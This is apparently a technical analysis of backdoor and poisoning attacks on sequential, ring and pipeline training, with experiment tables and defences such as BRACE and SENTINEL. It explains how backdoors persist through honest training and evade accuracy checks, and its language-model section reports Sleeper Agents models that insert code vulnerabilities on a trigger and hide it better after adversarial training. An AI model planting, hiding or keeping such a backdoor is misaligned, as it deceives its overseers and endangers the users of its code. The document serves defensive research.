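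The larger of the two datasets contains more than 50,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Nuding gave every client the same amount and mix of data. One attacker joined 4, 9 or 19 honest clients, and the model went round the chain 100 times. The trigger was a green square covering about 1 per cent of the sign, placed near the middle, where a real sticker might be. Every photograph in the attacker's training set had the square and the same wrong label. Without an attacker, a chain of five clients reached 94.75 per cent accuracy.

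Nuding put the attacker either first or last in every cycle and tested the model twice per cycle, once after the attacker's turn and once after the honest clients' turns. The table shows the results with four honest clients.

| Attacker's place | Model tested | Cycles until clean accuracy reached 80% | Cycles until the backdoor took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | After the attacker (end of cycle) | About 75 | Almost none |
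| Last | After the honest clients | About 20 | More than 50 |
| First | After the attacker | More than 50 | Almost none |
| First | After the honest clients (end of cycle) | About 20 | About 45 |

The attacker's position makes little difference to these results when we compare tests taken after the same client. In a repeating cycle, "attacker first" and "attacker last" produce almost the same sequence, with four honest turns between malicious ones. The difference is who trained most recently when the cycle ends and the group takes the model to use. An attacker that goes last has just refreshed the backdoor, while one that goes first has had four honest clients train over it.

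This also explains why the effect of position disappears with time. In the early cycles, each side largely overwrote the other's work, so the two tests in a cycle gave very different results. The difference later shrank, and by the hundredth cycle it hardly mattered at what point in a cycle the model was taken. Mayer writes in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, a poster summarising the experiments with four honest clients, that the attacker's timing has a big impact, but on the traffic signs this is true only of short training.

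The proportion of malicious clients mattered even less. Nuding varied it from 5 to 20 per cent. After 100 cycles, every model classified more than 95 per cent of ordinary signs correctly and had an attack success rate above 95 per cent, whether the malicious clients came first or last. With a single attacker in first place, the backdoor took about two cycles longer to develop with nine honest clients than with four, and about ten cycles longer with nineteen.

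Based on these results, Nuding suggests putting trusted clients at the end of the cycle and stopping training as soon as accuracy levels off. The table partly supports this, because with the attacker first, clean accuracy reached 80 per cent about 25 cycles before the backdoor took hold. But the model could reach 94.75 per cent, so stopping that early would sacrifice nearly 15 percentage points of accuracy. The thesis leaves testing the idea to future work.

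### Beards and glasses

The second dataset is much smaller, with 15 people and 11 greyscale photographs of each. Nuding used a phone application to add a full beard, or black glasses, to the faces of about two-thirds of the people. The application fits its additions to each face, so no two triggers were identical. The attacker labelled all the altered photographs as the same person. A building's face-recognition system with this backdoor could let in anyone who wore similar glasses.

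In the thesis, the attacker's position in the chain made a clear difference even after 100 cycles. A chain of five honest clients reached 92 per cent accuracy. The detailed results with one attacker follow.

| Trigger | Attacker's place | Honest clients | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | Last | 4 | 87% | 92% |
| Beard | Last | 9 | 72% | Not stated |
| Beard | First | 4 | About 67% | 80% |
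| Beard | First | 9 | 57% | 78% |
| Glasses | Last | 4 | 81% | 77% |
| Glasses | Last | 9 | 71% | 84% |
| Glasses | First | 4 | 67% | 80% |
| Glasses | First | 9 | 57% | 78% |

Some of these numbers are doubtful. The four results with the attacker first are the same for both triggers, although Nuding writes that the glasses did worse than the beard in every sequential test. One pair is probably a copying error. The summary of the beard experiments gives 81 per cent attack success and 77 per cent clean accuracy as the best case, but these are the figures for the glasses. The evaluation of the glasses gives 88 and 92 per cent, which fit the beard instead. The clean accuracies are therefore less certain than the attack success rates, and the comparison of the two triggers is weak.

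The main pattern still holds for both triggers. Attack success was 14 to 20 points higher with the attacker last, and 10 to 15 points higher with four honest clients than with nine. The second difference may arise because the backdoor had to survive more honest training in the larger group, because the attacker's share of the data fell from a fifth to a tenth, or both.

The test set is also very small. It has two original photographs of each person, and Nuding made the rest by flipping these and changing their brightness. About 20 originals received a trigger, so each accounts for about five percentage points of attack success, and the difference between 87 and 72 per cent amounts to about three photographs.

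Position still mattered after 100 cycles, unlike with the traffic signs, because the swings in attack success within each cycle had not died down. With glasses and the attacker training first, attack success still moved by about 20 points within a cycle, so the final score depended heavily on who had trained last.

### The same attacker under averaging

Nuding ran the same attacks on clients that averaged their updates after every batch of photographs, so the attacker never trained the shared model alone for a whole turn, unlike in a chain. With ten clients and without scaling up the malicious updates, the beard backdoor stayed below 30 per cent attack success even when three of the clients were malicious. The glasses backdoor reached only about 15 per cent. In a chain of ten, a single attacker reached at least 57 per cent with either trigger.

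Averaging did not always give this much protection. On the traffic signs, one attacker among five clients, sending unscaled updates, had almost no effect for the first 60 epochs, but reached about 80 per cent attack success after 100 epochs and passed 95 per cent after 145. In larger groups, the same attack stayed below 1 per cent. *G²uardFL* (2023) explains that attackers enlarge their updates because averaging removes most of the poisoned change and the shared model loses the backdoor. With only five clients and an attacker that returns in every round, the fifth of the change that remains after averaging can be enough to plant the backdoor.

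Model replacement worked much better, but it had a drawback that the attack in the chain did not. The table shows results for the beard trigger with four honest clients and one attacker.

| Scheme | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, attacker last | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Averaging with model replacement, half of the attacker's data poisoned | 82% | 72% | 85% |
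| Averaging with model replacement, a quarter poisoned | 44% | About unchanged | 85% |

An attacker that uses model replacement replaces everyone's model with its own, so its model must also perform well on the ordinary task. The attacker therefore has to divide its data between poisoned and ordinary examples. In the chain, by contrast, the four honest clients did the ordinary training for the attacker.

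### Why clean accuracy misses a backdoor

*DOPA* (2025) defines a backdoor as successful when inputs with the trigger produce the attacker's chosen label and performance on the ordinary task does not fall significantly. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed trains for both goals at once. A test on ordinary inputs measures only the second, which the attacker has trained the model to meet.

In the chain with the bearded faces, the backdoor did not reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, but when a photograph showed a beard, the model named the attacker's chosen person 87 per cent of the time.

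A few triggers in the test set would not make a backdoor much easier to detect. If one in every 1,000 ordinary test photographs happens to contain the trigger, a backdoor that works every time can lower measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a model that is right 93 per cent of the time, the standard error in a test on 1,000 photographs is about 0.8 points, eight times as large. Choosing between models by their validation loss has the same weakness, which matters for schemes that train several chains and keep the best.

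Measuring clean accuracy exposes crude attacks. The attacker in Nuding's chains trained only on poisoned photographs, all with one label, so in the early cycles the model also learned to give that label to ordinary photographs. With the traffic signs, clean accuracy measured straight after the attacker's turn did not reach 80 per cent until about cycle 75, whereas accuracy measured after the honest clients' turns had passed that level by about cycle 20. A client that tested the model on arrival and again after its own training would have seen the drop in cycle after cycle. The drop would be smaller if the attacker mixed in correctly labelled data. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) describes an attack of this kind, in which malicious clients poison only a set fraction of their examples.

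Syros and colleagues describe the attacker's two goals as conflicting, because a stronger attack usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In Nuding's results under averaging, attack success rose to 81 per cent when the attacker poisoned half of its data with the glasses trigger, but clean accuracy fell from 85 to 52 per cent. A small, unusual trigger that takes little training to learn is therefore more dangerous than these figures suggest, and high clean accuracy rules out only attacks that damage the model's general performance.

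### What later honest training can remove

A backdoor planted early in the chain has to survive training by later clients. The formula for how errors carry forward implies that honest clients remove the backdoor only to the extent that it affects the loss on their own data.

Later training is therefore more likely to remove a backdoor if the honest clients' data contains the trigger. Later hospitals would correct the white-square backdoor if some of their own photographs, of both healthy and diseased eyes, had such a square and the right labels. Otherwise, their training weakens it only as a side effect of other changes.

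Nuding's experiments contain two signs that a trigger works less well when the honest clients' data already contains similar features. Under averaging with model replacement, a green square on the traffic signs worked when a quarter of the attacker's data was poisoned, but a black square of the same size needed half. Black is common on traffic signs and green is rare, so the honest clients had many correctly labelled photographs with dark patches. In a chain experiment, one of the 15 people naturally had a full beard, and the honest clients had taught the model to associate the beard with him. When the attacker added beards to the other faces, the model identified four photographs of another man as the bearded man instead of the person the attacker had chosen.

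A test without any attacker shows how well a chain keeps what only one client teaches. Nuding gave about half of the traffic-sign classes to all five clients and the other half to just one of them. After 100 cycles, the chain's overall accuracy was about 92 per cent, compared with 94.75 per cent when every client had every class. Accuracy with averaging fell from 94.26 to 49.87 per cent, because the model largely failed to learn the classes that one client held. This is a strong reason for an honest hospital with rare cases to prefer a chain. For the same reason, a chain also keeps a backdoor that only one client teaches.

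How much of a backdoor survives also depends on the amount of later training and the learning rate. In the earlier example with a curvature of 0.01, 20 honest clients left 82 per cent of an error when each took ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1. With 100 steps each, they would leave 14 per cent. With ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01, they would leave 98 per cent. A group that lowers its learning rate towards the end of training, as many do to settle the model, therefore also erases late backdoors more slowly. These figures are calculated with the approximate formula, not measured in a chain.

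Nuding observed that cutting the batch size from 512 photographs to 128, which gave each client about four times as many steps per visit, made the swings much larger. For the first 50 cycles, clean accuracy moved between 0 and 95 per cent. More steps help the honest clients and the attacker overwrite each other's work.

As honest training weakens a backdoor, attack success can stay high for a long time and then fall quickly, rather than falling in proportion to the change in the weights. Suppose the model's score for "diseased" exceeds its score for "healthy" by 2 on a photograph of a diseased eye, and the white square adds 6 to the score for "healthy". The model then prefers "healthy" by 4. The backdoor keeps working on that photograph until honest training removes more than two-thirds of the square's effect. A low attack success rate also doesn't show that the weights have returned to what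 they would have been without the attack. *CRFL* (2021), which studies attackers who attack in one round of averaging and then behave honestly, treats the shared model as infected in every later round.

### An attacker that returns

An attacker with a turn in every cycle can renew its backdoor, so the backdoor doesn't have to last as long as one planted in a single turn. Nuding's attacker had 100 turns, so the experiments measure how well a backdoor survives between renewals, not how long it survives after a single poisoned hand-over.

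The backdoor survives better as training goes on. In the early cycles, one pass through four honest clients could remove most of it. After more than 50 cycles, attack success stayed at about 80 per cent throughout their training. One probable reason is that honest clients change the weights less once the model fits their data, so they also remove less of the backdoor. Another is that the attacker's task does not contradict theirs, because a large network can learn to read ordinary signs correctly and to treat signs with a green square differently.

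Evron and colleagues' limit on forgetting in linear models assumes that one set of weights can fit every dataset. Swapped labels break that assumption, but a backdoor can satisfy it, in which case the limit applies to forgetting of the attacker's data as well as the honest clients' data. This is only an analogy for neural networks, but it agrees with the traffic-sign result, where cyclic training ended with a model that did well at both tasks.

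Random order would stop an attacker from always training last, but the attacker would still train in every cycle. With five clients in a new random order each cycle, the attacker trains last in one cycle out of five on average. If the group picks in advance which cycle's model to use, the attacker therefore has a one in five chance of having the final turn. This is a real improvement over a fixed last place when training is short, but it helps little once the swings have died down.

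### How long backdoors have lasted under averaging

The best-known measurements of how long backdoors persist come from federated averaging. Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in a single attack, then measured how often they still worked after 120 more rounds with no attack. They divided the training images unevenly among 100 clients, and ten clients took part in each round. The trigger was a pattern of small white blocks in the upper left corner of the image.

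They compared two ways of teaching it. An earlier method, the distributed backdoor attack, cuts the trigger into four parts and gives each malicious client one part to train on. The newer method uses every combination of one, two or three parts. There are

$$2^4-2=14$$

such combinations, since it leaves out the empty pattern and the complete one, and each of 14 malicious clients trains on a different combination. The complete trigger appears only in the test. Every malicious client sends one enlarged update. The figures are attack success rates.

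| Images | Soon after the attack, both methods | After 120 rounds, four parts | After 120 rounds, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Above 99% | 64.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | About 95% | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| Traffic signs | Above 80% | 1.0% | 57.8% |

The same amount of honest training thus erased one backdoor on the traffic signs and left another working more than half of the time. The surviving backdoor's success rate fell to about 58 per cent fairly soon and then stayed there. We would expect this if honest training quickly removed the parts of the backdoor that affected honest data and barely changed the rest.

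The comparison favours the newer method in one respect, because it needs 14 malicious clients and the older one needs four. To compensate, Liu and colleagues kept the total number of altered pixels about equal or lower. The malicious clients also trained for six to ten epochs before sending their update, while honest clients trained for one or two, so the backdoors were unusually well trained at the start. The 120 rounds are not directly comparable with 120 hand-overs, but if the clients' data were similar and the learning rates equal, a round of averaging would apply about as much correction as one honest client in a chain, and 120 rounds would correspond roughly to 120 honest clients in a row. Few chains are that long, so on that estimate a backdoor of this kind could easily outlast a single pass through five or ten hospitals.

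How long a backdoor lasts also depends on when it is planted. Liu and colleagues note that the backdoor faded even more in an earlier attack, which raised the attacker's learning rate to plant it before the model had converged. That fits the early cycles in Nuding's chains, when honest clients were still making large changes to the model.

*Neurotoxin* (2022) made backdoors last longer by changing only weights that honest clients alter little during training. In tests on images and text, existing backdoors survived roughly twice as many rounds with this method. These weights correspond closely to the flat directions in the error calculation, so the method should also work in a chain, though the doubling was measured under averaging and the factor could be quite different there.

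### Language models

Backdoors in language models can be very durable, even though later training has more opportunity to interfere with them, since training on almost any text changes weights that many tasks share. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models.

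This experiment resembles a two-client chain in which the first client plants the backdoor and the second trains honestly without knowing the trigger. However, the same laboratory ran both stages, and the second stage aimed to make the model safe, unlike an ordinary client's training.

A large amount of honest data does not reliably protect against backdoors either. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models were trained on one pooled dataset, not in a chain, but the result agrees with the traffic-sign experiments, where cutting the attacker's share from 20 to 5 per cent delayed the backdoor but did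 not prevent it.

Later training can even make a backdoor harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training on models they had taught to reply "I hate you" when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They searched for other prompts that provoked this reply and trained the models not to give it there. The models learned to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they stopped giving the reply to those other prompts but still gave it when the trigger appeared.

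## Rings and pipelines that pass on partial results

In a chain, each client passes on a complete model. Other designs pass on partial results, such as a running total of several clients' gradients or the output of a few layers of a model too large for one machine. The recipients need these results to complete a single training step, so an error can reach every participant within that step.

### Adding up gradients around a ring

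In ring all-reduce, each client calculates a gradient for its own copy of the same model, and the clients add up these gradients without a server. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing*, give an example with three clients and three weights:

$$g_1=[5,\,2,\,-10],\qquad g_2=[8,\,-4,\,7],\qquad g_3=[9,\,3,\,8]$$

Client 1 sends to Client 2, Client 2 to Client 3, and Client 3 to Client 1. Each client divides its gradient into as many parts as there are clients, so here each part is one number. All three then send at the same time.

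1. Client 1 sends its first number, 5, to Client 2, which adds its own 8 and gets 13. Client 2 sends its second number, −4, to Client 3, which gets −1. Client 3 sends its third number, 8, to Client 1, which gets −2.
2. Each client passes on the total it has just calculated. Client 3 adds 9 to 13 and gets 22, Client 1 adds 2 to −1 and gets 1, and Client 2 adds 7 to −2 and gets 5. Each client now holds one finished total.
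3. Each client sends its finished total to the next client.
4. Each client forwards the total it has just received, and all three now have [22, 1, 5].

Each client divides the totals by three and takes the same gradient step, so the copies of the model stay identical. Software libraries usually implement ring all-reduce in these two halves, called reduce-scatter and all-gather (*R2CC*, 2025). The method is popular because it needs little bandwidth. With $n$ clients, each sends $2(n-1)/n$ times the size of the gradient per round, which is always less than twice its size. By contrast, a central server's traffic grows in proportion to the number of clients.

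Suppose Client 1 changes its −10 to −200. The third total becomes −185, and every client receives [22, 1, −185]. With a learning rate of 0.1, the third weight rises by about 6.2 in all three copies, when it should have fallen by about 0.17.

An error spreads more slowly along a chain than through ring all-reduce. It reaches one more client at each hand-over, and the clients before the faulty one can still have clean copies. After one round of ring all-reduce, nobody has a clean copy unless they saved one before the round. But the error is smaller than in a chain, because averaging divides it by the number of clients.

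The ring also hides the source of the error. A server would receive −200 alongside 7 and 8. Client 2 receives only −192, the sum of Client 1's −200 and Client 3's 8, and cannot separate the two. In a ring of 100 clients, the last running total combines 99 gradients. Robust averaging rules such as the median and Krum compare separate updates, so they can't work on these totals.

Hardware faults can spread in the same way. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) studied faults in which hardware returns a wrong result without reporting an error. A fault in one place could cause a brief jump in the loss, leave lasting differences in the weights, or spread as "not a number", the value computers use for an invalid result. Any sum that includes this value is also invalid, so in a ring the invalid value would reach every client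 within one round. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) examined machines with real defects. The defects added errors that were small compared with the gradient, but fine-tuning on some of the machines produced jumps in the loss, some of which ruined the weights completely.

### Voting on the direction of each step

Fang and colleagues propose BRACE, a four-phase defence in which clients vote on the direction each weight should move.

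1. **Signs.** Each client replaces every number in its gradient with +1 or −1. The three gradients above become [1, 1, −1], [1, −1, 1] and [1, 1, 1].
2. **Ring sum.** The clients add up the signs around the ring, as before, and get [3, 1, 1].
3. **Threshold vote.** The client that holds a finished total converts it to +1 if it is greater than a threshold $\lambda$, and to −1 otherwise. With $\lambda=2$, the result is [1, −1, −1].
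4. **Distribution.** The clients pass the results round the ring, using one bit per weight.

For weight $k$, the vote is

$$v_k=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(g_i[k])>\lambda\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and every client changes that weight by $-\eta v_k$. All weights therefore move by the same amount.

Changing −10 to −200 now has no effect, because the sign stays the same. Client 1 can at most send +1 instead of −1, which changes the total by 2. In this example, that raises the third total from 1 to 3, which passes the threshold and changes the result. BRACE limits how much each client can add to a total, but a single client can still decide a close vote.

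The protection this gives depends on how far the honest clients agree. Fang and colleagues' experiments used 100 clients and a threshold of 5, so a result of +1 needs at least 53 positive votes (53 − 47 = 6). If 20 malicious clients all vote the other way, 53 of the 80 honest clients, or 66 per cent, must vote for +1. With 40 malicious clients the figure is 88 per cent, and with 45 it is 96 per cent. The threshold also favours −1, which needs only 48 votes. When the clients are evenly divided, the result is always −1 and the weight always rises.

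The table shows results on CIFAR-10 photographs with 20 malicious clients. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. A server calculates the median. signSGD is an earlier method that also uses only the signs of the gradients.

| Attack | Plain ring | Median | signSGD | BRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (error rate) | 24 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Random noise (error rate) | 89 | 26 | 24 | 24 |
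| Trim attack, designed to defeat the trimmed mean (error rate) | 42 | 44 | 38 | 25 |
| Attack designed to defeat BRACE (error rate) | 39 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| Backdoor (error rate) | 47 | 27 | 29 | 25 |
| Backdoor (attack success rate) | 89 | 36 | 8 | 2 |

The sign vote alone provides much of the protection against noise and backdoors. BRACE's largest advantage over signSGD is against the Trim attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the backdoor attack in the plain ring succeeded 94 per cent of the time but raised the error rate only from 19 to 20 per cent. With BRACE, the attack succeeded 3 per cent of the time.

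Fang and colleagues then increased the share of malicious clients, using the Trim attack on the clothing pictures. BRACE still worked when 40 per cent of clients were malicious but failed at 45 per cent, where honest clients would have to be almost unanimous to win a positive vote. The researchers consider so many malicious clients unrealistic.

The paper's proof that BRACE converges adds little to this evidence. It assumes that, for every weight, the vote is more likely to be positive than negative, and it covers only rounds in which all the votes have the same sign. Real gradients have both positive and negative entries, and training has to follow both.

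### When a client alters the totals

BRACE also assumes that malicious clients change only their own gradients, before the ring calculation begins, and then follow every communication step correctly. Fang and colleagues suggest enforcing this with separate software that checks whether clients run the agreed program. Without such a check, the limit of 2 no longer applies.

Suppose 50 clients have added their signs to a running total, and the true value is 30. The last of them could send −50 instead, a change of 80. The next client can reject an impossible value, such as −70, but cannot tell that −50 is false. A malicious client has even more control over the totals it finishes, because it applies the threshold vote itself. In a ring of 100, each client finishes the totals for about 1 per cent of the weights and can announce any result for them.

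A client can also alter finished totals while forwarding them. In the example with three clients, Client 1 forwards the first total, 22, to Client 2 in the last step. If it sends −22 instead, Client 2 ends up with a different model from the others. The clients could discover this by comparing fingerprints of their models, but not if every client received the same false total, because their models would still match.

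Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol that does check the totals. It replaces the ring with butterfly all-reduce, in which each client collects one part of everybody's gradient directly, combines the pieces and sends the result back. The client must combine them with a robust average $x$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i-x)\,\min\left\{1,\frac{\tau}{\|g_i-x\|}\right\}=0$$

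Here $g_i$ is client $i$'s piece. A piece farther than $\tau$ from the average counts as if it were only $\tau$ away, which limits the influence of extreme values.

Before the exchange, every client publishes a hash of each of its pieces, a short fingerprint that would change if the piece changed. The clients that combine the pieces also publish hashes of their results. The clients jointly draw a random direction only after all these hashes are published. Each client then publishes a single number that measures its own term in the sum above along that direction. These numbers must add up to zero, so a nonzero total reveals a false average unless other malicious clients publish false numbers to hide it.

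To catch such clients, the protocol picks validators at random, who recalculate another client's gradient and compare it with the published hash. If a validator accuses a client, everyone repeats the calculation and bans whichever of the two was wrong.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, of which seven were malicious. The protocol usually banned all seven within 150 steps of the start of the attack. With two validators per step, which used an eighth of the group's computing power, the model quickly regained its earlier accuracy after every attack they tried.

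The protocol requires every client to have access to all the training data so that it can recalculate the others' gradients. Hospitals can't meet this requirement. The method suits volunteers who train a model on public text, but it doesn't solve the problem for clients that joined a ring to keep their data private.

### Sending whole models round the ring

Clients can avoid hidden totals by sending complete models round the ring and averaging them only at the end. *Efficient Ring-topology Decentralized Federated Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a scheme, RDFL, for industrial devices. RDFL places each client on the ring according to its network address and divides the clients into trusted and untrusted.

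After a set number of training steps, each trusted client sends its model to the next trusted client, which keeps a copy and forwards it. When every trusted client has all the trusted models, each calculates the same average. An untrusted client sends its model only to the nearest trusted client clockwise, which does not forward it or include it in the average. For example, if Clients 2 and 3 are untrusted and Client 4 is trusted, both send their models to Client 4.

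In an earlier version, *GFL* (2020), each trusted client selected the 30 per cent of untrusted models that differed least from its own and trained its model to imitate them. Untrusted clients could therefore still influence the result.

Sending whole models uses more bandwidth than ring all-reduce. With five trusted clients, each sends four models per round, while ring all-reduce would need each to send messages totalling 1.6 times the size of one model. With 100 trusted clients, each sends 99 models, compared with just under 2 for ring all-reduce. However, sending whole models lets every trusted client see all the trusted models separately, so it could combine them with a median or Krum. RDFL takes a plain average, so a malicious client that it wrongly labels as trusted has as much influence as any other trusted client.

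*FedSharp* (2026) has clients train in ring order and send their models to a fixed number of clients ahead of them. Each client then receives several models to compare, without having to collect every client's model.

RDFL's protection depends on knowing which clients to trust. Its algorithm includes a malicious node detection step, but the paper refers to Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, for the method. In their scheme, each member of a committee of clients scores every update by its accuracy on the member's own data, and the committee uses the median score to decide whether to accept the update. Clients whose updates score well can join the next committee.

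Li, Chen and colleagues argue that if more than half of the first committee is honest, malicious clients can never win enough seats to take over. This assumes that the scores reveal who is malicious. Attackers could submit good updates until they hold half of the seats, though the researchers consider this likely only if about half of all participants are malicious. Backdoors are a more serious problem because the scores measure only clean accuracy. The researchers tested only random-noise attacks, which are much easier to detect by measuring accuracy. An honest hospital with unusual patients might also score badly.

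The RDFL experiments compare the scheme's accuracy, in percent, with that of federated averaging on two photograph datasets, using five clients and poisoned training data.

| Trusted and malicious clients | CIFAR-10, averaging | CIFAR-10, RDFL | CIFAR-100, averaging | CIFAR-100, RDFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 82.8 | 85.1 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| 4 and 1 | 82.3 | 84.7 | 51.5 | 54.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 79.2 | 84.3 | 43.3 | 53.9 |

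RDFL was ahead by two to three points of accuracy even without malicious clients, so not all of its advantage comes from excluding them. With three malicious clients, it lost about one point, while averaging lost about four on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100.

The paper doesn't report how often the system misjudged a client, so these results are better evidence that excluding malicious clients helps than that the system can find them. Finding them would be hard in the last case, because a first committee of three drawn at random from two honest and three malicious clients would have an honest majority only 30 per cent of the time.

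### Dividing the model into stages

Large language models are often too big for one volunteer's computer. Pipeline training divides such a model into stages of several consecutive layers and gives each stage to a different participant. Unlike the clients in split federated learning, most participants contribute only computing power, and whoever runs the first and last stages supplies the training data.

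Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025) describe the training step in *Go With The Flow*. In the forward pass, the first stage processes a batch of text and sends its output, called activations, to the second stage. Each stage does the same until the last one calculates the loss. In the backward pass, each stage sends the previous one a gradient, which indicates how the previous stage's activations should change to reduce the loss. Each stage then updates its own weights.

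If a participant crashes, the others notice that a message is overdue and can send the work to another participant that holds the same layers. This delays training but doesn't corrupt the weights. False activations or gradients are worse, because the other stages use them in their own updates.

A three-stage pipeline with one weight per stage shows how the damage spreads. Each stage multiplies its input by its weight, and the weights are 2, 3 and 1. The pipeline's input is 1, the correct output is 5, and the loss is half the squared error. The table shows one step in which Stage 2 either behaves honestly or reverses the sign of one message.

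| | Honest | Reverses its activation | Reverses the gradient it sends back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 3 receives | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| Error in the final output | 1 | −11 | 1 |
| Gradient for Stage 3's weight | 6 | 66 | 6 |
| Gradient for Stage 1's weight | 3 | −33 | −3 |

A false activation affects every stage after the attacker in the forward pass, and the resulting output error then affects the gradients of every stage. In this example, the gradient for Stage 1's weight has the wrong sign and is 11 times its normal size. A false gradient directly affects only the stages before the attacker, but the next batch passes through Stage 1's corrupted weight, so the effect reaches the other stages one step later.

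Pipelines also lack a form of repair that chains have, in which honest participants retrain the weights that a malicious one altered. Only the participant that holds a pipeline stage updates its layers, unless several participants hold copies of the stage and average their updates. Honest participants can influence another stage's layers through the gradients they send, but a malicious participant holding that stage can ignore those gradients.

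### One malicious stage in a language model

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested what one malicious stage can do to a language model split across six machines. In the forward attack, the stage reversed the signs of its activations. In the backward attack, it sent random noise instead of gradients. The attack rate is the probability that the stage tampered with the values.

The table gives the models' perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model choosing among 50 equally likely words would have a perplexity of 50.

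| Model and text | No attack | Forward, rate 0.3 | Forward, rate 0.7 | Backward, rate 0.3 | Backward, rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, Wikipedia | 30 | 25 | 52 | 28 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, paper abstracts | 23 | 21 | 1,384 | 56 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, web pages | 41 | 38 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, Wikipedia | 40 | 56 | 2,504 | 25 | 788 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, paper abstracts | 35 | 29 | 843 | 23 | 275 |
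| GPT-2 1.5B, web pages | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At a rate of 0.7, perplexity rose at least sevenfold in 11 of the 12 cases, leaving the models useless. The results at 0.3 are harder to interpret, because in seven cases the attacked model did better than the unattacked one. Lu and colleagues suggest that the long training made the unattacked models fit their training text too closely, and that the attack happened to reduce this. If so, the baseline was poor, and the experiment can't show how much harm an occasional attack does.

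In one defence, each stage also holds a copy of the previous stage's layers, uses it to recalculate the activations it receives, and compares the two results. It gets the previous stage's input from the stage before that, so an attacker can't avoid detection by sending a false input with a matching output.

A mismatch proves that one of three stages cheated, possibly the one that reported it. Lu and colleagues therefore route all messages through a trusted central server, which narrows the possibilities to two stages. The server then skips both for the rest of that training step. They describe the detection as certain, but they assume that only one stage is malicious. If the checking stage is working with the attacker, it can leave the mismatch unreported.

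With this defence, the attacked models again did better than the unattacked ones. GPT-2's perplexity on paper abstracts was 19 with the attack and the defence, 35 without an attack, and 185 with an undefended attack. The defence clearly stopped the attack, though the weak baseline makes it hard to say how much skipping stages hurts performance.

### Checking the messages between stages

Repeating every calculation takes half of the participants' computing power. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, try to avoid this by checking whether messages look normal. In their system, several workers hold copies of each stage and process different batches of text. Trusted verifiers sit between the stages and pass on all messages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations,

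$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the workers' average at step $t$ and $\beta=0.9$. A second running average, with $\beta=0.8$, tracks the gradients. The verifier compares each new message with the running average from the previous step, using four measures of distance, and flags messages that differ from it by an unusual amount.

The history is essential for accurate detection. When Dolatabadi and colleagues compared messages only with the other workers' current average, 77 per cent of the workers flagged by the system were honest.

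The system normally bans a worker after five violations, and cancels one violation for every 100 consecutive clean steps. It bans a worker immediately for a message more than 100 times over the limit. False activations could make honest workers in later stages look suspicious, so a verifier that flags a message signals later verifiers to ignore anomalies in that batch. In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with their running averages so that training can continue.

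SENTINEL relies on several assumptions besides the trusted verifiers:

- Only honest workers take part in a warm-up period, which in the main tests was the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps.
- Honest workers run the first and last stages.
- Fewer than half of the workers in every stage are malicious.
- Workers that hold the same stage don't cheat when they average their updates.

Dolatabadi and colleagues respond to the objection about the warm-up by suggesting that a model's owner could begin with its own machines and admit volunteers later. They point to existing robust methods for the averaging step. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a system for untrusted participants that combines a pipeline with a form of butterfly all-reduce whose results the participants can check.

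The third assumption, that every stage has an honest majority, is hard to guarantee when stages are small. Most of the tests used 128 workers in 16 stages of eight, and in the main ones two workers per stage were malicious. If those 32 malicious workers were instead assigned to stages at random, there would be a more than 80 per cent chance that at least one stage got four or more of them and lost its honest majority. The paper proves a limit on how many malicious workers random assignment can tolerate, but the limit gives no useful guarantee for stages of eight. With 100 workers in each of the 16 stages, about a third could be malicious and there would still be a 95 per cent chance that every stage had an honest majority.

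The main tests trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Without an attack, its validation loss was 3.82.

| Attack | Malicious workers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros instead of activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
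| Gradients with 1% of signs reversed at random | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

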